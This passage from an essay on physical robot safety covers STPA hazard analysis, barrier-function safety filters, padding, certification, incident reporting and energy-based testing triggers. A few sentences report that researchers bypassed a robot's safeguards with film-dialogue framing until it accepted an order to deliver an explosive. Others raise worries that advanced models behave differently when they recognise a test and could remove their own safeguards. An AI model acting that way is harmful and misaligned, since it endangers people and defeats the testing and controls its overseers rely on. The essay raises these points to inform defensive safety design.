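2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back.
3. Find the situations in which each command would be unsafe. A command can be missing when the system needs it, present when it does harm, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied for too long or too short a time.
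4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur, and why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

### A short analysis of a robot and a pressurised can

Suppose a warehouse robot picks up cans of bear repellent, like the one a machine punctured at Amazon in 2018. The loss to prevent is injury to workers, and the dangerous state is a can releasing its contents where people can inhale them. An inventory system assigns the robot an item to fetch. The robot's controller commands the gripper and wheels and receives readings from a camera and a force sensor.

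| Command | Unsafe control action | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Assign an item | The stock system assigns a pressurised can to a robot that cannot limit its grip | Only robots with a suitable gripper may receive pressurised cans |
| Close the gripper | The controller squeezes a can harder than the can's wall can withstand | Grip force must stay below the limit for that can |
| Hold the can | The controller lets go before the can is resting on a shelf | The gripper must stay closed until the shelf supports the can |
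| Drive | The controller drives over a place where a can has fallen | The robot must not enter floor space that it hasn't confirmed is clear |
| Stop | The controller does not stop after the robot drops a can | The robot must stop as soon as it loses an item |
| Warn staff | The controller warns staff several minutes after a leak begins | The warning must reach staff within seconds |

In the fourth step, an engineer asks, for example, why the controller might squeeze too hard. The stock record might list the can as an ordinary bottle, or a technician might have fitted harder gripper pads without changing the force limit. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements and human confusion among the causes that STPA can help to anticipate. The engineer could add a spring that physically limits the grip, and make the stock system reject any new product until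 someone records whether it is pressurised.

This analysis doesn't require knowing how the controller works, so it applies to a short list of rules as well as a neural network. It also covers several possible explanations of the Amazon accident at once.

STPA would help engineers to recognise that a robot needs a rule such as "do not leave a knife where a toddler may find it", but they would still need a reliable way to enforce it. A spring can limit grip force, but no comparable part can enforce the rule about the knife. Alt and colleagues point out that a kitchen with a child in it has too many possible situations for anyone to list all the safe ones.

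### How STPA compares with older methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA has found every cause the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. The published comparisons below are less favourable to STPA.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the ways each part could fail. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Twenty-one students, in three groups of seven, used each method once, on software for train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision warnings.

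| Method | Share of all safety requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 |

STPA took the longest but produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they measure the relative length of each method's lists, and a long list can still omit the most important danger. The experiment also produced only three lists per method, all from students with little experience in safety analysis.

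*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a car's collision avoidance system. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. STPA missed eight of the hazards that FMEA found, which contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. STPA gave more detailed causes, while FMEA included a way to rank the hazards. A different researcher did each analysis, so some of the differences may come from the researchers rather than the methods.

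A large company can apply STPA with few staff. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot aimed to keep online services running, so it is only indirect evidence about injuries. Engineers have also used STPA on robots. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), for example, applies it to a robot that assists with breast X-rays.

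Leveson and Thomas's handbook applies the method to a large automated factory vehicle that relied on scanners to avoid hitting workers. Workers elsewhere in the company had switched off similar scanners when they malfunctioned and held up production, and the next operator would have had no sign that they were off. Calculating how often the scanner's electronics fail would not have revealed this problem. The analysts proposed a warning light or sound, and motors that would stop when they met unexpected resistance.

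### A filter between the controller and the motors

A runtime safety filter checks each command before it reaches the motors and changes only those that would be unsafe. Engineers often build these filters with a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from a forbidden state. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains the general method and uses a simple linear form of it.

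Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall and d_min the smallest distance allowed. The barrier function is

h = d − d_min,

which is positive while the robot is far enough away. The filter requires that h never shrink faster than α × h per second, where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. Since h shrinks at the robot's speed v, this gives

v ≤ α(d − d_min).

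If α is 1 per second, d is 0.8 metres and d_min is 0.5 metres, the limit is 0.3 metres a second. A command to drive at 0.2 passes through unchanged, and one to drive at 0.5 is reduced to 0.3. The limit falls as the robot approaches the wall. If the robot always drives at the limit, h falls from 0.3 metres to 0.11 after one second and 0.04 after two, approaching zero but never reaching it.

Almost any robot's processor could run the filter, which needs one subtraction, one multiplication and one comparison per check. At 200 checks a second, that is 600 operations a second, less than a ten-thousandth of the arithmetic that MonoRace's small drone-control network requires.

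The guarantee depends on the measurement of d. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.3 metres, it reports 1.1 metres when the wall is 0.8 metres away, and the filter allows 0.6 metres a second, twice the correct limit. The robot keeps approaching until the sensor reads 0.5 metres, when the wall is only 0.2 metres away. If the error were more than 0.5 metres, the robot would hit the wall while the filter still calculated that it was safe.

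An engineer who knows the largest likely error can subtract it from every reading. With a 0.3-metre allowance, the robot in this example would still stop in time, but it would stop 0.8 metres from the wall when the sensor was accurate, which may be too far for it to do its job. An allowance doesn't help if the sensor misses an obstacle altogether, as the mowers' sensors missed hedgehogs.

The simple formula also assumes that the obstacle stays still and that the robot can slow down instantly. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the limit becomes 0.3 − 1.6 = −1.3, so the robot would have to back away at 1.3 metres a second. A heavy robot needs a version of the filter that accounts for its braking distance.

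### Filters on real robots

*ORN-CBF* (2025) tested a learned barrier function on a small ground robot among randomly placed obstacles. The filter ran 200 times a second on the robot's own computer and performed significantly better than methods that planned a short distance ahead, although each method had only ten runs. The researchers also flew a small quadcopter with four laser distance sensors, but a separate computer did the calculations. A learned filter that has to interpret the drone's surroundings may not fit on such a small aircraft, although the one-line formula would.

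Using cameras makes filters cheaper to install but harder to compute. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that was trained in simulation and then ran on a wheeled robot using only a colour camera. Each check took 9.2 milliseconds on an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX, the same model of computer that MonoRace used for vision. The filter reduced collisions with both fixed and moving obstacles, but the robot ran out of time slightly more often because it slowed down in crowded places.

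Caution can be a bigger drawback on a robot with legs. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested safety filters on a four-legged Unitree Go2 crossing a 25-centimetre gap. In simulation, a filter that only avoided danger rarely let the robot complete the jump. A second filter was designed to get the robot to the far side but didn't account for what came next, so the robot could fall on landing. The paper's own filter required a safe crossing, a safe landing and continued stability afterwards. It succeeded significantly more often than the other two and also worked on the real robot. A filter for a humanoid would similarly need to account for what happens after a movement.

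These filters enforce limits that engineers can express as numbers. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives the example of pouring hot water, which is safe over a mug and dangerous over someone's hand. A filter that only limits the arm's speed would allow both. The article summarises a paper in *Science Robotics* by Alexander Robey and colleagues, who argue that one check at the end is not enough. They recommend written rules for the AI model, safety checks at several stages, and training data that includes safety information.

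That advice is sensible for robots that run large models. In one cited experiment, researchers bypassed a robot's safeguards by presenting their instructions as film dialogue, and the model accepted an instruction to deliver an explosive. A distance filter would have kept the robot from bumping into things on the way, but it would not have prevented the delivery. A mower, however, cannot process written rules, and its manufacturer would gain more from a better lift sensor.

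### Limits built into the machine and its site

Slowing a robot down reduces the force of a collision more than making it lighter does. For the 15-kilogram robot that bumps into someone's chest, halving the speed halves the peak force. Halving the robot's effective mass reduces the force by only about 24%, because the person's mass also affects the collision. However, a slower robot gets less done, and a lighter one may not manage its load. For a humanoid that might fall on someone, making the robot lighter or shorter matters more than lowering its speed.

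Soft padding spreads the collision over a longer time. If the robot's padding is as stiff as the person's chest, the two together are half as stiff as the chest alone, and the permitted speed rises from 0.54 to 0.76 metres a second. The padding would compress by about 11 millimetres, so a thinner layer would flatten completely and stop cushioning the impact. Padding on the arm also doesn't protect a person from a knife in the gripper.

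Engineers can combine soft materials with a filter that limits contact force. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a soft, air-powered limb that pressed against a force plate. The filter kept the force below a set limit at all three levels of caution the researchers tried. The setup relied on an overhead camera that tracked markers on the limb, which would be hard to arrange in a home.

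Restricted areas keep people and machines apart. A fence does this even if the robot's software fails, whereas a boundary on a digital map works only if the robot locates itself correctly. Keeping people out can create other dangers, as at Ocado's Andover warehouse, where firefighters could not enter the robots' grid. Leveson and Thomas note that a factory cannot simply put a fence around a large vehicle that has to move through it.

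A warehouse can also separate goods that are dangerous together or dangerous for a robot to handle. It might store pressurised cans in rigid crates, away from chargers and the robots' routes, and have people pick them by hand. This would take some space and labour and depend on correct stock records, but it would work with any controller.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, recommend combining checks on a robot's commands with hardware safeguards suited to the particular machine. Using both helps mainly because they fail in different ways. An intruder who changes the software can disable the command checks but cannot remotely remove a spring or a fence. Alt and colleagues worry that an advanced robot could physically remove its own safeguards. A humanoid with capable hands could conceivably do this, but a mower could not unscrew its blade guard.

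### Mandatory testing and certification

Perlo and colleagues propose mandatory testing and certification for embodied AI, with stricter requirements for riskier systems, so a toy would need far less testing than a car. They also support industry-led standards while legislation is being developed. Certification would matter most for household robots, because even EU law currently lets most manufacturers assess their own machines.

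Outside testing would cost more per robot for companies that sell fewer robots. If testing cost €100,000 per model, a company that sells 100,000 mowers would pay €1 per mower, while a company that sells 500 specialised robots would pay €200 per robot. Small manufacturers might abandon useful products, including aids for disabled people, or keep selling an old design to avoid testing a safer one.

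Software updates complicate certification. Requiring a new certificate for every update would delay fixes for dangerous flaws, but never requiring one could soon leave the certificate describing software that no robot runs. One solution is to certify the emergency stop, force limits and runtime filter separately, and to require new tests only when an update could affect them. This works well for a mower or a factory arm, but less well for a household robot whose main danger is a bad decision by its most frequently updated software.

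Regulators also need useful safety tests to require. Alt and colleagues propose red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a robot behave dangerously. They want to use real robots because they expect advanced models to recognise simulations and behave differently in them. However, real tests are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical, such as using a real toddler to test whether a robot will hand over a knife. A small drone controller can't recognise a test, but it still needs real test flights because simulations are inaccurate.

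Governments could start by certifying what engineers can already measure, such as stopping distance, contact force and the time a blade takes to stop. Certifying a robot's judgement before good tests exist might give buyers false confidence.

### Shared records of incidents

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argued in 2020 that companies repeat one another's mistakes because AI lacks the shared records that aviation has. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to a flight recorder, to store their sensor readings and internal state.

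The two ideas would work well together, because an accident like the one at Amazon is hard to explain without the machine's own readings. A useful report would include the software version, the last readings and commands before the accident, and how many hours similar machines had worked. Even a cheap mower could store its readings, since an hour of them at 100 bytes a second would take up 360 kilobytes.

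A household robot with cameras would need much more storage, and its recordings could reveal a family's private life. Companies may also fear that their reports will help people sue them. NASA's confidential reporting system for US aviation, which has run since 1976, is a partial solution. It removes names from reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations.

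If incident reporting were entirely voluntary, companies that stayed silent would benefit, because those that reported honestly would appear to have more dangerous robots. Mandatory reporting would avoid some of this bias, but serious cases would be hard to find if companies had to report every minor collision, such as a robot vacuum bumping into a chair. Reports could be mandatory for injuries, fires and failures of a safety function, and voluntary for near misses.

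### Energy, mobility and exposure as triggers

A law could require outside testing for machines based on how much energy they can release, whether they move around and who is near them. EU drone rules already use similar physical criteria. An operator must register if a drone weighs at least 250 grams or could transfer more than 80 joules to a person in a collision, regardless of what software flies it.

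No one appears to have proposed in detail how to extend this approach to robots in general, although RAND's recommendation to limit robots' strength and speed has a similar aim. A law could, for example, require outside testing for any autonomous machine that moves among untrained people if it can release more than 80 joules in a collision or fall, or if it has a blade, a hot surface or a dangerous load.

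| System | Energy in a collision or fall | Moves among untrained people? | Blade, heat or dangerous load? | Outside testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum, 4 kg | 0.2 joules | Yes | No | No |
| Robot mower, 10 kg at 0.5 metres a second | 1.3 joules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MonoRace drone in a closed arena | 385 joules | No | No | No |
| The same drone over a public park | 385 joules | Yes | No | Yes |
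| Humanoid at home, 60 kg | About 500 joules | Yes | Depends on the task | Yes |
| Language model in a data centre | None | No | No | No |

This rule would cover the mower and the humanoid, which compute thresholds miss, and would exempt the vacuum. An inspector could check most of it by weighing the robot and measuring its speed, without access to the controller. The rule could not replace compute thresholds, because it would not cover a language model that might help someone make a weapon.

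The 80-joule trigger is open to dispute. In the earlier collision example, the chest absorbed only 1.6 joules at the contact-speed limit, so a machine could stay well below 80 joules and still hurt someone. But a 1.6-joule trigger would cover a one-kilogram toy car travelling at two metres a second. Its manufacturer, which already follows toy safety rules, would have to pay for additional testing that would probably prevent very few injuries.

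Manufacturers could also avoid testing by limiting a robot's speed in software and later selling an update that removes the limit. A regulator could prevent this by basing the rule on the highest speed the motors can produce, but that would penalise companies whose software limits are reliable. The rule would also miss a light, slow household robot with a weak arm, which could still hand a knife to a toddler. Covering every robot that can pick up objects would close that gap but also include a toy arm that stacks plastic blocks.
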